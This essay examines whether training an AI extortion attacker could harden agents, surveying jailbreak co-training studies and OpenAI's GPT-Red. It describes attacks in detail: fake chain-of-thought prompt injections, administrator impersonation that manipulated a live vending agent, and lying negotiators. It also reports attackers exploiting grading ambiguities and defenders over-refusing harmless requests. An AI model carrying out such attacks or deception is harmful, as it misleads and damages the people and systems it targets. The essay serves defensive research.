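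A model with fixed weights can still be open to extortion if it adapts within an interaction. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), researchers first trained an agent against a varied pool of simple opponents, so that it learned to identify its opponent during play and respond accordingly. They then froze this agent's weights and trained a second agent against it, and the second agent learned to extort the first. Language models also adapt to what they read in a conversation, so a developer can't assume that a deployed model is safe from shaping just because its weights no longer change. But the agents played the prisoner's dilemma, and the result may not carry over to negotiation in words.

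### Why the mix of opponents matters

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained "learning-aware" agents, which observe many episodes in a row and so can see how an opponent's behaviour changes. When trained only against naive learners, these agents learned to extort, even when they started out defecting every time. When two of these extorters then trained against each other, both became cooperative, because an extorter rewards its opponent for cooperating more.

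Learning-aware agents that trained only with each other from the start never escaped mutual defection. Each agent updated its policy only after a long series of episodes, so none saw another learn, and they couldn't discover that their behaviour could influence an opponent. When the group also included naive learners, the learning-aware agents learned to extort by playing against them, and then pushed each other towards cooperation.

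They didn't stop extorting, however. They worked out from the play whom they were facing, cooperated with other learning-aware agents and kept exploiting naive ones. Something similar happened in a more complicated game, in which two agents pick apples that grow faster if somebody cleans a river. The naive agents did more of the cleaning but still earned more than they did alongside agents trained by other methods, so in this case they benefited from the relationship despite being exploited.

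The 2026 study of in-context learners found the same sequence. Agents first learned to extort, then became more cooperative when two of them trained against each other. Training in a mixed pool combined both steps.

In *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2019) ran a tournament in which 204 strategies played one another. Extorters that couldn't adapt did badly.

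| Strategy | Share of matches won | Points per turn | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained strategy | 23% | 2.94 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0% | 2.64 | 69 |
| Extortion with k = 3 | 86% | 1.81 | 202 |
| Always defect | 93% | 1.81 | 203 |

An extorter usually wins its matches, meaning it scores more than its opponent. But the extorter with k = 3 spent about 69% of its turns in mutual defection, so its own score was very low even though it beat most opponents. The top strategies had been trained to maximize their total score over many opponents. They cooperated with each other and extorted some weaker strategies. When Knight and colleagues simulated evolution, with higher-scoring strategies becoming more common, only high-ranking strategies survived.

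A developer who selects threat-makers by how often they beat their opponents would therefore get something like the strategy that came 202nd, while selecting by total earnings would produce a more selective extorter. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, human players also kept extorting when they earned a bonus for outcompeting their partner.

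Experiments in which people faced extortionate programs had mixed results. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) describes an early one in which people cooperated only half as often with an extortionate program as with a generous one, and generosity earned more. But *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortion did better when the game lasted long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. This fits Press and Dyson's reasoning, because punishing a fixed program won't make it relent. If people also gave in to real threats more readily when a machine made them, a leaked threat-maker would be more dangerous than its skill alone would make it. However, a game with small stakes is weak evidence that people would behave this way.

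### What the games leave out

None of these extorters could state a demand. They could only cooperate or defect, so their opponents had to infer from the results what would be rewarded. This resembles Christiano's implicit extortion, in which the extorter punishes refusal without announcing a threat. A threat-maker trained on language would announce its demand before doing harm, and its target could question it, negotiate, or ask someone for help. Garcia Segura and colleagues limited even their language models to one token per move, and say that allowing conversation could change the results substantially.

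The prisoner's dilemma also differs from the constructed example in that carrying out a threat brings no immediate loss. Defecting earns a player 1 or 2 points more than cooperating in the same round, so an extorter who punishes an opponent gains immediately and gives up only the chance of cooperation later. In Chicken, aggression can hurt the aggressor, but both drivers choose at the same moment, whereas an extorter waits for the victim's answer before deciding whether to do the harm.

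Repetition matters even more. These agents learned over hundreds or thousands of rounds, and a victim that suffered in one round could do better in the next. A real extorter may make a single demand and do irreversible harm if the victim refuses. It isn't clear from these games whether a target trained over many rounds would recognize that situation or would hold out, expecting to win in later rounds.

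### What follows for training a threat-maker

Agents in these games learned to extort without being spiteful, when they were trained only to maximize their own payoffs. A company that trains negotiating agents for long-run profit against counterparties that adapt could therefore produce extorters unintentionally. The mathematics of extortion in repeated games has also been public since 2012. One might conclude that deliberately training a threat-maker adds little hazard.

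That argument is weaker than it seems. Extortion appeared when an agent's reward covered a period in which its opponent adapted, and agents that ignored their opponent's learning ended up defecting instead. So extortion can arise from a particular kind of training, which a developer can choose to avoid. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS learned when to choose each of two moves, and nobody could use that to extort a hospital. A capable threat-maker is dangerous because it can find a victim's weak points and word a credible demand, and these experiments give no reason to think that a model would learn to do this by accident.

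The experiments do give a reason to worry about the target, because the long-run reward that can teach it to refuse threats can also teach it to exploit how its opponent adapts. If the environment lets the target harm the threat-maker, the target may use that ability for profit as well as for defence. A developer could reduce the risk by giving the target no way to do harm in training, but the target would then get no practice at holding back when it could do harm.

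The evidence that the mix of opponents affects what an agent learns is stronger, since the effect appears in several experiments with different algorithms. But the learning rule and the reward also affect the outcome. When Meulemans and colleagues trained their agents in the same mixed group with M-FOS's learning rule, the whole group ended up in mutual defection. Garcia Segura and colleagues got cooperation instead of exploitation by changing only the shaper's reward.

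A threat-maker trained only against other extorters may become cooperative and so useless as a sparring partner, while one trained only against targets that give in easily may never learn to deal with one that resists. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that unbending strategies can foster fairness and cooperation, which is good for the victim but again leaves the developer without an adversary. The developer would probably have to keep some easily extorted agents in the training pool so that the threat-maker keeps making threats.

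A mixed pool is likely to make the target behave better towards strong opponents than towards weak ones. A developer who tested it only against capable threat-makers could see it cooperate and resist pressure, and miss that it extorts opponents who give in. She should therefore also test it against compliant opponents, including ones that never threaten it. Knight and colleagues' method could help in simple games, because it needs only a record of play to estimate how closely a strategy resembles extortion. For conversations, she would need another way to measure whether the target makes its opponents worse off for refusing.

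## Experiments that train language-model attackers and defenders together

The extorters in those games chose between two moves. A threat-maker that uses language can also choose what to say, and the main argument for building one is that it would find weaknesses nobody had thought to list. Researchers have tested a version of this claim on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model do something its developer has forbidden. They trained attackers and defenders together, then compared those defenders with others trained more cheaply.

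### Attacks that adapt

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, a method in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. As attacker, it rewrites the requests it is given, disguising harmful ones and making harmless ones look suspicious. As defender, it answers the rewritten requests. Each role reasons privately first, so the other can't read its plan. A separate classifier then judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused. The defender scores by refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so it can't win by refusing everything, and the attacker gets the opposite score.

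Liu and colleagues also trained the same 14-billion-parameter model only as a defender, on a fixed set of attacks, to find out what the adapting attacker contributed. Both versions practised on ordinary requests to keep them good at conversation. Self-play improved safety by 17.33% over training on the fixed set.

That figure is a relative average, and the benefit varied considerably between tests. On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, the attack success rate (the share of attacks that achieved their goal) was 74.2% for the original model, 50.5% after training on fixed attacks and 37.2% after self-play. On a set of "Do Anything Now" (DAN) jailbreaks, both trained versions had a rate of about 10%.

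The defender trained on fixed attacks quickly became almost perfectly harmless against them, so it looked better during training, but it did worse on unfamiliar attacks. A developer who judged a target by its record in sparring could similarly overestimate how well it would handle unfamiliar threats.

The attacker also gained from training against a defender that kept learning. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, a single tactic accounted for 86.3% of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. This variety helps the defender, but co-training also leaves behind an attacker with a wider range of tactics.

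The 17.33% figure comes from comparing an adapting attacker with a fixed set of prompts. It doesn't show whether a trained but frozen attacker that wrote new prompts for each batch would have done as well. OpenAI made that comparison more directly when it built GPT-Red. Training time is not much of an objection to self-play, which took only 44–48% longer than training the defender alone.

Liu and colleagues tested for two side effects, over-refusal and loss of general ability. The Qwen models kept their ability to follow instructions and refused few harmless requests. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, did worse. The share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests it answered fell from 98.4% to 93.6%, and its score on an instruction-following test fell from 24.7% to 21.4%. Neither kind of test would show whether training the same weights to attack had made the defender more likely to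 attack someone.

### Stronger attackers

A developer also has to decide how capable the attacker should be. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained separate attacker and defender models with a method they call AdvGRPO. They trained the attacker alone first, then alternated, freezing one model while the other learned. The defender always had 7 billion parameters, while the attacker had either 7 or 14 billion.

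| Test of the defender | Before training | After a 7-billion attacker | After a 14-billion attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, HarmBench | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| Attack success, DAN | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| Attack success, WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 99.2% | 95.6% | 88.8% |
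| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 95.6% | 95.6% | 93.6% |
| General knowledge, MMLU | 73.5% | 73.4% | 73.3% |

The larger attacker produced a more robust defender on all four safety tests, and the defender's general knowledge hardly changed. But on WildJailbreak the defender refused 11.2% of harmless requests, up from 0.8% before training. A target trained against a threat-maker could fail in a similar way, by refusing to deal with people who merely bargain hard.

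Two attackers are weak evidence of a trend. When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated their full procedure three times, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak had a standard deviation of 5.4 points, so the 10.5-point gap between the two attackers is suggestive at best. The training method may matter more than the attacker's size. AdvGame, an earlier co-training method, reduced attack success on WildJailbreak to 8.5% with an attacker of only 7 billion parameters, although its defender answered just 81.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest.

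The attacker's starting skill seems to matter too. When the attacker had no solo training, the average attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 21.8% to 32.1%, and results varied much more between runs. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that if both models start from scratch, the defender wins too easily, because deflecting a weak attack is easier than discovering a good one. If this holds for threats, a developer would need a competent threat-maker before co-training began, and would have to guard it from then on.

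Training also accounts for much of an attacker's skill. After researchers removed its safety training, one 14-billion-parameter model succeeded in 55% of its HarmBench attacks on GPT-4.1, while a model of the same size trained as an attacker succeeded in 91%. The trained attacker still succeeded 82–93% of the time across two benchmarks against three models it had not encountered in training. Someone who stole such an attacker could therefore use it on other companies' systems, and could not get an equally good one just by removing a public model's safeguards. Nobody has measured whether skill at making threats transfers in the same way.

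AdvGRPO's attacks narrowed to a small set of framings during training, which Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect is why the defender stayed vulnerable to DAN. Self-RedTeam's attacks stayed varied while its defender was learning, so co-training can preserve variety but doesn't guarantee it. Two techniques for keeping the attacker's wording unpredictable didn't fix AdvGRPO's narrowing, because the attacker can vary its words while keeping the same strategy. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding new strategies directly, or adding jailbreaks from other sources to the defender's training.

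### An attacker rewarded for profit

Jailbreaks have no price, and the attackers above earned their reward from a judge's verdict. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, rewarded an attacker only for the money it made, which is how a developer would probably reward a threat-maker. They used four games, each with at most ten turns, in which the players could send messages as well as act:

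- In ultimatum bargaining, two players divide 100 points. Each has a cost of 30, so a deal leaves 40 points of profit to share. Without a deal, both get nothing.
- In a first-price auction, two bidders each value an item at 30. The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid.
- In bilateral trade, a buyer who values a service at 80 haggles with a seller whose cost is 40.
- In the provision-point game, two players each gain 70 if a project goes ahead. Their contributions must total 100, and they get their money back if the total falls short.

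The attacker was GPT-5.2, and its weights never changed. A program wrote variations on the attacker's instructions, played each one against the target, kept those that earned the most, and repeated the process. Judging by the settings, there were five rounds of about a dozen variations each. No judge labelled the messages, and nobody supplied a list of attacks. The targets were six models, including GPT-5.2 itself.

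Wang and colleagues then used the results to protect the targets, which they called hardening. They picked the episodes in which a target had done worst, had the target model summarize its mistakes as a short list of rules, and put the rules at the top of its instructions. The table gives average profits per episode in ultimatum bargaining, with the attacker's results averaged over 20 episodes.

| Target | Attacker before search | Attacker after search | Target before hardening | Target after hardening |
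|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

Before the search, the attacker took about half of the available profit. Afterwards, all six targets lost money on average, though they could have broken even by walking away. The two players' profits add up to 40 whenever they reach a deal, but the averages in GPT-5.2's row add up to only 26. This implies that GPT-5.2 made no deal in about 7 of the 20 episodes and lost about 20 points in each of the others.

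The attacker's average profit also rose against every target in the other games, by 6 to 23 points in the auction, 19 to 31 in trade and 10 to 56 in the provision-point game. GPT-OSS-120B did worst in the provision-point game, where the attacker earned the full 70 points. The target must therefore have paid for the whole project, spending at least 100 points on something worth 70 to it.

Hardening made the targets profitable again on average in ultimatum bargaining, trade and the provision-point game. In the auction, it eliminated the episodes in which the attacker won for almost nothing. But in ultimatum bargaining, the hardened targets earned only 1.6 to 9.3 points, when an even split would have given them 20. The averages don't show whether the targets still conceded too much or rejected deals worth taking.

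Most of these results also come from the attacker whose episodes supplied the rules, so they are a weak test of the rules. Wang and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that the rules held up in most settings when they repeated the search against hardened targets, though a minority needed further rounds. They propose alternating the two steps, which would be co-training without changing the weights.

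The attacker in this study relied mainly on ordinary negotiating pressure, false claims about the rules, and pretending to be an official. It sometimes warned of penalties for refusing, but it had no means of imposing them. These warnings were therefore lies about the rules, and a target that ignored them lost at most a deal. A target trained only on such warnings would learn that they are empty, just as it would from a fixed list of threats that nobody carries out.

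A profit reward alone therefore produced an attacker that deceived but did not extort, partly because the games offered no way to harm the other player beyond refusing to deal. If harm had been possible and more profitable than lying, the same search might well have selected threats.

### Cheaper ways to find weaknesses

An attacker can also find weaknesses without adapting to its target. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, a Microsoft Research post from May 2026, Huang, Payne and colleagues had a language model turn each of 2,500 Wikipedia articles, on subjects as varied as poker and climate science, into about 12 negotiating tactics. They gave the resulting tactics, roughly 30,000 in all, to a GPT-5 agent that was buying coffee beans. They didn't train the attacker or adjust the tactics to suit the seller.

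The seller valued its beans at $4 each and the buyer at $8, so any price in between suited both. When GPT-5 played both sides without special tactics, all 1,000 rounds ended in that range. When the buyer used the tactics, GPT-5 sold at a loss in 0.5% of interactions, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2% and the much smaller Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. Many of the tactics were absurd, such as claiming that an invented treaty capped the price of beans. When Huang and colleagues simply asked models for adversarial tactics, they got familiar ones, which sellers handled well.

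These rates aren't directly comparable with Wang and colleagues' much larger results, because Huang and colleagues averaged over a whole pool of tactics, most of which failed, while Wang and colleagues kept the instructions that earned most against a particular target. An attacker who noted which of the 30,000 tactics worked and reused them would presumably do much better than 0.5%. Much of an adaptive attacker's advantage may come from such selection, which doesn't require training a new model.

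Training the weights does work, however, and can teach even a small model to exploit a much larger one. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to maximize its own payoff in a game where two players exchange messages and then propose how to divide some coins. Each player is privately dealt a hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the hands determine which player values the coins more. The opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, frozen and set to reason only briefly. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit it, sometimes by misstating which hand beats which. GPT-OSS-120B accepted these claims, although it could have checked them against the rules.

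Piche and colleagues also produced agents that the small model couldn't exploit, without building a special attacker. The agents played against their current and earlier selves under a training rule that favours helping an opponent after things have gone well and hurting it after they have gone badly. They learned to respond greedily to a greedy opponent and to cooperate again once the opponent did. A new learner trained against these agents ended up cooperating because that gave it the highest reward.

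This is an attractive alternative to a threat-maker, but it has drawbacks. Two of eight training runs produced agents that were simply greedy. Against unconditional cooperators, the agents earned 44.9 points to their partners' 37.1, so they took some advantage of partners who wouldn't retaliate. Their protection also depended on punishing the opponent. In this game an agent punishes by claiming more coins and loses little by doing so, whereas refusing an extorter can mean a large loss.

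A developer could reasonably start with a large pool of generated tactics, then search for instructions that work against her own target, and train an attacker's weights only if the cheaper methods stop finding failures. An attacker made by searching for instructions consists of text and a model that other people can already use, so leaking it would help a criminal less than leaking trained weights would. But a commercial model may refuse to make serious threats however she phrases the instructions, in which case she would have to train a model that doesn't refuse.

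### Why refusing threats is different

A language model should always refuse a jailbreak. It should also always refuse a prompt injection, in which somebody tries to turn an AI agent against its user by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. The agent loses nothing by ignoring those instructions, so a program can score each episode separately and mark every refusal as correct.

A threat can't be scored this way. In the constructed example, refusing can lose fewer points over a series of demands, but in any one episode it may lose 10 points, while meeting the demand loses 3.

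For Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues prove that the defender's answer to any prompt will be safe if attacker and defender both reach a point where neither can improve by changing its policy. The proof assumes that the defender can always score zero by refusing, whatever the attacker does. A target facing a threat can guarantee itself nothing better than a loss of 3, which it gets by paying, provided the threat-maker does no harm after payment. The same kind of reasoning would therefore lead the target to give in.

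Wang and colleagues' hardened targets present a similar problem. The obvious lesson of their worst episodes is to reject any deal that leaves you worse off than walking away would. That rule works very well in those four games, but a target following it would give in to some threats. If an extorter really will do 10 points of harm, giving up 3 points is better than walking away. A developer therefore can't assume that a model which has become good at rejecting bad deals has also become good at refusing threats.

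She could avoid the difficulty by deciding beforehand that the target should always refuse, and scoring every payment as a failure. Co-training would then work much as it does for jailbreaks. The attacker would look for wording that made the target pay, and the target would learn to resist it. The attacker would never need to carry out a threat, even in simulation, and it wouldn't learn when carrying one out is profitable. This is probably the safest way to use a trained attacker, and the results on jailbreaks apply to it most directly.

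It leaves two problems unsolved, though. The target would still refuse extorters who never give up, and it would still need practice at telling threats from ordinary bargaining. An attacker could provide that practice by disguising honest offers as threats and threats as honest offers, much as Self-RedTeam uses harmless requests that look harmful. But a program would need reliable labels for both, which are hard to get when the default is in dispute.

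In the closest published training experiment on threats, Oesterheld and colleagues avoided the question of when a model should refuse. If GPT-3.5 gave in to an ordinary threat 30% of the time, they aimed for the same rate for threats against its surrogate. They say it is unclear whether never giving in is a reasonable strategy. For more complicated situations, they suggest measuring how much other agents can extract from the target with each kind of threat. That test would need an agent skilled at extraction, so a developer who trained a target without a threat-maker might still want one to test it.

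## GPT-Red, an attack model that OpenAI trained and kept internal

In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, a language model it had trained to attack its other models. GPT-Red specializes in prompt injection rather than extortion, but it is the closest large-scale precedent for training a threat-maker. OpenAI built a highly skilled attacker to protect a product, and then had to decide who could use the attacker and how much to publish.

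### How OpenAI trained it

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it further by reinforcement learning. This training took about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the same stage of a recent commercial model. They call it the largest documented safety training run.

In each episode, a defender model worked on an ordinary task, such as searching the web, reading email or writing code, until a program interrupted it. GPT-Red then received a goal, such as making the defender leak simulated private data, and could alter one thing that an outsider might control, such as a web page or the body of an email. It could try drafts on the defender and revise them before submitting a final version. GPT-Red earned a reward if the final attack worked and obeyed the rules. The defender earned a reward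 if it resisted the attack and finished its original task.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders at once. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, the attacks that beat one often failed against the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses. A threat-maker trained this way would probably become better at finding an unfamiliar target's weaknesses, which would make it more useful as a sparring partner but also more dangerous if its developer lost control of it.

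The attackers also learned to exploit the scoring. In one episode, the defender's instructions banned unusual symbols, and the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, which the grading program counted as a violation. OpenAI later revised these environments to remove such ambiguities. A threat-maker would have more ambiguity to exploit, because even people disagree about where bargaining ends and extortion begins.

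### What the trained attacker added

Wallace and colleagues compared three attackers in a smaller experiment. One was a frozen model that followed instructions to attack, another was a frozen model that could also test its drafts on the defender, and the third learned through self-play. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. But neither frozen model had been trained to attack, so the experiment doesn't show whether an attacker has to keep learning while the defender trains or only has to be good at attacking.

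OpenAI used the simpler arrangement for GPT-5.6, the model family it released in July. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red finished its training first and then wrote attacks for GPT-5.6 to train on. Wallace and colleagues used the weaker half of one set of attacks for training and kept the stronger half for testing.

OpenAI and the press have published several success rates for attacks on GPT-5.6, and these rates measure different things. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) gives the figure for GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the most precise figure for indirect injections. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the developer's instructions. An indirect injection arrives in material the agent reads while working. The figures for GPT-Red's attempts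 are for Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's attempts at direct injection | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red's attempts at indirect injection | 3.77% |
| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | under 23% |
| Scenarios and classes of attack left out of training | 11% to just under 50% |
| Human attacks from a 2025 competition | 0%, after correcting one grading error |

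The strongest attacks had worked more than 90% of the time against GPT-5, released a year earlier, so the improvement is large, but it is uneven. Attack success rates on material left out of training are much higher than the 0.05% OpenAI advertised, although Wallace and colleagues chose that material to be hard and say that grading errors keep any model from a perfect score.

Even 3.77% may be too high if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within about 18 attempts at that rate, compared with nearly 1,400 at 0.05%. Real attempts aren't independent, since some scenarios are easier than others, but the example shows why a low success rate per attempt doesn't make an agent safe. TechRepublic adds that the tests are OpenAI's own and don't measure the chance of a breach in actual use.

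How much of the improvement came from GPT-Red is unclear, because OpenAI hasn't published results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks, and the earlier models used for comparison differ in many other ways. Some of those models had also trained against precursors of GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues say that OpenAI began using the precursors' attacks with GPT-5.2, but the announcement says it began with GPT-5.3.

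This discrepancy affects how much improvement can be attributed to the precursors. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), scores on an older test of injections hidden in connected apps rose from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 to 0.971 for GPT-5.2. If the precursors helped train GPT-5.2, they may account for some of that jump. If they were first used with GPT-5.3, other work produced it. OpenAI was already doing related work on its Atlas browser. According to its post about the browser, internal automated attacks uncovered a new class of injections and led the company to release a newly trained version of the browser's agent.

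The training also doesn't seem to have made GPT-5.6 more resistant to jailbreaks that unfold over a conversation. In tests with these, Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI regards those results as provisional, and GPT-Red was trained less on jailbreaks and long conversations than on injections. Still, if resistance to injections doesn't reliably carry over to jailbreaks, a developer shouldn't expect it to carry over to threats, which differ from injections much more than jailbreaks do.

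OpenAI says GPT-5.6 kept its general abilities and didn't start refusing legitimate requests, but the announcement gives no figures. Figures are needed because the academic experiments with jailbreaks found that a stronger attacker could make a defender refuse more harmless requests.

### Signs of general attack skill

OpenAI wanted an attacker that would work against unfamiliar models in unfamiliar settings, and GPT-Red seems to do this. OpenAI tested it on scenarios from the 2025 competition, in which people had tried to hijack AI agents, and which differed from GPT-Red's training tasks. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers.

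Training accounts for only part of that gap. Wallace and colleagues found that the ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it wrote attacks without testing them. It did much better once it could try drafts on the defender, and GPT-Red did better still. They also caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. Comparing the 84% with the 3.77% for GPT-5.6 doesn't measure progress, because the first is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red eventually succeeded, while the second is calculated per attempt.

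Another experiment compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 on ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent. Both models could carry lessons from one task to the next. They did about equally well on the easy tasks, but GPT-Red kept finding attacks after GPT-5.5 stalled.

GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an Andon Labs agent called Vendy that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy sets prices, orders stock and talks to customers. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of Vendy and a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red then sent the live agent a message with false details that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator. It got Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the results.

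The harm was small, but GPT-Red had succeeded against a live system after practising on a copy of it. A criminal with a leaked threat-maker could try the same thing by simulating a company's negotiating agent and rehearsing threats on it until one worked. Rehearsing against a person would be harder, because nobody has an accurate simulation of a particular human victim.

GPT-Red is much less skilled at attacks that require a conversation with the target, according to MIT Technology Review. Extortion usually requires one, because the victim asks questions, stalls or makes a counteroffer, and the extorter has to respond without losing credibility. GPT-Red's success is therefore good evidence that large-scale training can produce a general attacker, but weaker evidence that the same method would produce a skilled extorter.

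### Keeping the attacker internal

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys so that outsiders can't use the malicious skills GPT-Red learned in training. When GPT-5.6 was trained against GPT-Red's attacks, it received them only as text and was rewarded for ignoring them and completing its task, never for writing a successful attack. It also doesn't share GPT-Red's trained weights. In Self-RedTeam, by contrast, one model played both attacker and defender.

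A developer who had decided that her agent should always refuse threats could copy this arrangement closely. She would train the threat-maker first, keep it in a restricted environment, have it write many threats, and train the target to refuse them. But the target can't learn from a fixed list of threats that refusing makes threats rarer. To learn that, it would have to train against a threat-maker that kept adapting. The threat-maker could still have separate weights, but she would have to run it for longer and connect it to more of her systems.

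OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal but wants employees to be able to use it against different products in different ways. Wallace and colleagues report that it responds well to examples and general guidance about which strategies to try. Those qualities make it useful for testing, but they would also help anyone who misused it. OpenAI also plans to train stronger attackers as its defenders improve. A developer that followed the same plan with a threat-making agent could not delete it after one round of training.

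Wallace and colleagues don't describe how OpenAI protects GPT-Red's weights, perhaps because a public description would help a thief. An unrelated break-in shows that outsiders can sometimes reach a company's internal systems. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes how, in late July, researchers from the security company Hacktron exploited a flaw in third-party forum software to get into the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of some OpenAI users, including employees whose accounts were linked to internal email. The researchers were looking for flaws to report, and the attack took them less than three days. A company can guard model weights much more tightly than user accounts, but access to an employee's account may help a thief get closer to the weights.

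A leak would also hurt other people more than it hurt OpenAI, because GPT-5.6 has trained on GPT-Red's attacks and other companies' agents mostly haven't. Similarly, if a threat-maker leaked, its developer's own agent would be the best prepared to resist it, while everyone else would face a skilled extorter without practice. A developer who counts only the effects on her own products will therefore underestimate the hazard.

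### Whether somebody else could build one

OpenAI withheld the model but published a paper outlining its training loop, reward rules and types of environment, with examples of successful attacks. The paper can help other companies protect their agents, and it lets outsiders criticize the approach, but it doesn't give complete instructions for training such a model. *Climbing the Hill* (2026), a paper on training attackers against leading models, points out that OpenAI has released neither GPT-Red nor the details of its training.

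Chris Choquette-Choo, one of GPT-Red's creators, told MIT Technology Review that training a "super-attacker" from the published idea is "not a trivial thing that someone could easily do". OpenAI's researchers had spent more than a year on it, with the resources of a very rich company. *Climbing the Hill* offers some independent support, reporting that two earlier methods for training attackers failed against leading models because the attacker never found a single attack that worked. Reinforcement learning therefore had nothing to reward, and the attacker couldn't improve. OpenAI avoided this problem by starting with a very capable model and giving it many defenders and a way to test its drafts.

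Building a weaker attacker is much easier. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes a prompt-injection attacker with only 1.5 billion parameters, which researchers trained to test their defence. They adjusted only a small set of added weights, which reduces the compute needed for training. In *Learning to Inject* (2026), researchers also trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, but an evolutionary search did about as well against two models with 4 billion parameters. They attributed this to such small models being relatively easy to attack. Someone targeting a poorly defended agent may not need to train anything.

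A good harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work, can also make up for a weaker model. Bruce Schneier argues in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that smaller open models with sophisticated harnesses can match leading ones. His example is Aisle, a Czech company that used a smaller model to reproduce results from Anthropic's Mythos in finding software vulnerabilities. Schneier is writing about hacking in general, but OpenAI's experiments partly support his claim for injections, since GPT-5.5 became much more effective when it could test its attacks. On the hardest data-theft tasks, though, the harness wasn't enough, and GPT-Red's training made a difference.

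Outsiders can also discover individual attacks without a comparable model, so keeping GPT-Red internal can't guarantee that its attacks stay secret. OpenAI presented "fake chain-of-thought" as one of GPT-Red's discoveries. In this attack, the injected text imitates the defender's private reasoning, so the defender treats the attacker's conclusions as its own. An independent team developed a very similar attack around the same time, as part of a winning entry in a contest OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI maintains that GPT-Red found its version before the other team first wrote about theirs, but the paper now acknowledges the concurrent work.

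Choquette-Choo's claim is therefore plausible if it means that few people could build an attacker as strong as GPT-Red against the best-defended models. It is less reassuring about the harm imitators could do, because criminals can choose easier targets. This matters even more for extortion, because many potential victims are people or small companies that have never practised refusing threats. An imitation threat-maker could make money from them even if it were far weaker than the original.

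On the other hand, the easier it is to build a useful extorter from public models, the less a leaked threat-maker would add to what criminals already have. A leak would matter most if the trained model could extort victims who resist extorters built from public models. To estimate how much a leak would add, a developer would need a comparison like the one OpenAI made with GPT-5.5 on hard tasks, which she could run in simulation before deciding whether to keep the threat-maker.

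### What OpenAI didn't test

Wallace and colleagues report no tests of how GPT-Red behaves when nobody has asked it to attack. They mixed some of OpenAI's ordinary training into the run to preserve instruction-following and honesty, but do not report whether GPT-Red remained honest. They also do not say whether it became more willing to deceive its users, attack systems outside its assignment or help with other kinds of harm.

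This is a missed opportunity, because GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5. OpenAI could give both models the same tests of ordinary behavior and see what changed. The comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of learning to attack, since the run included other training, but a large difference would be a warning to anyone planning to train a threat-making model.

OpenAI has run tests of this kind on other models. Its system card for GPT-5.6 reports that, in coding tasks, the model goes beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 does, though still rarely. OpenAI doesn't connect this with GPT-Red, and too much else changed between the two models to attribute the increase to GPT-Red's attacks.

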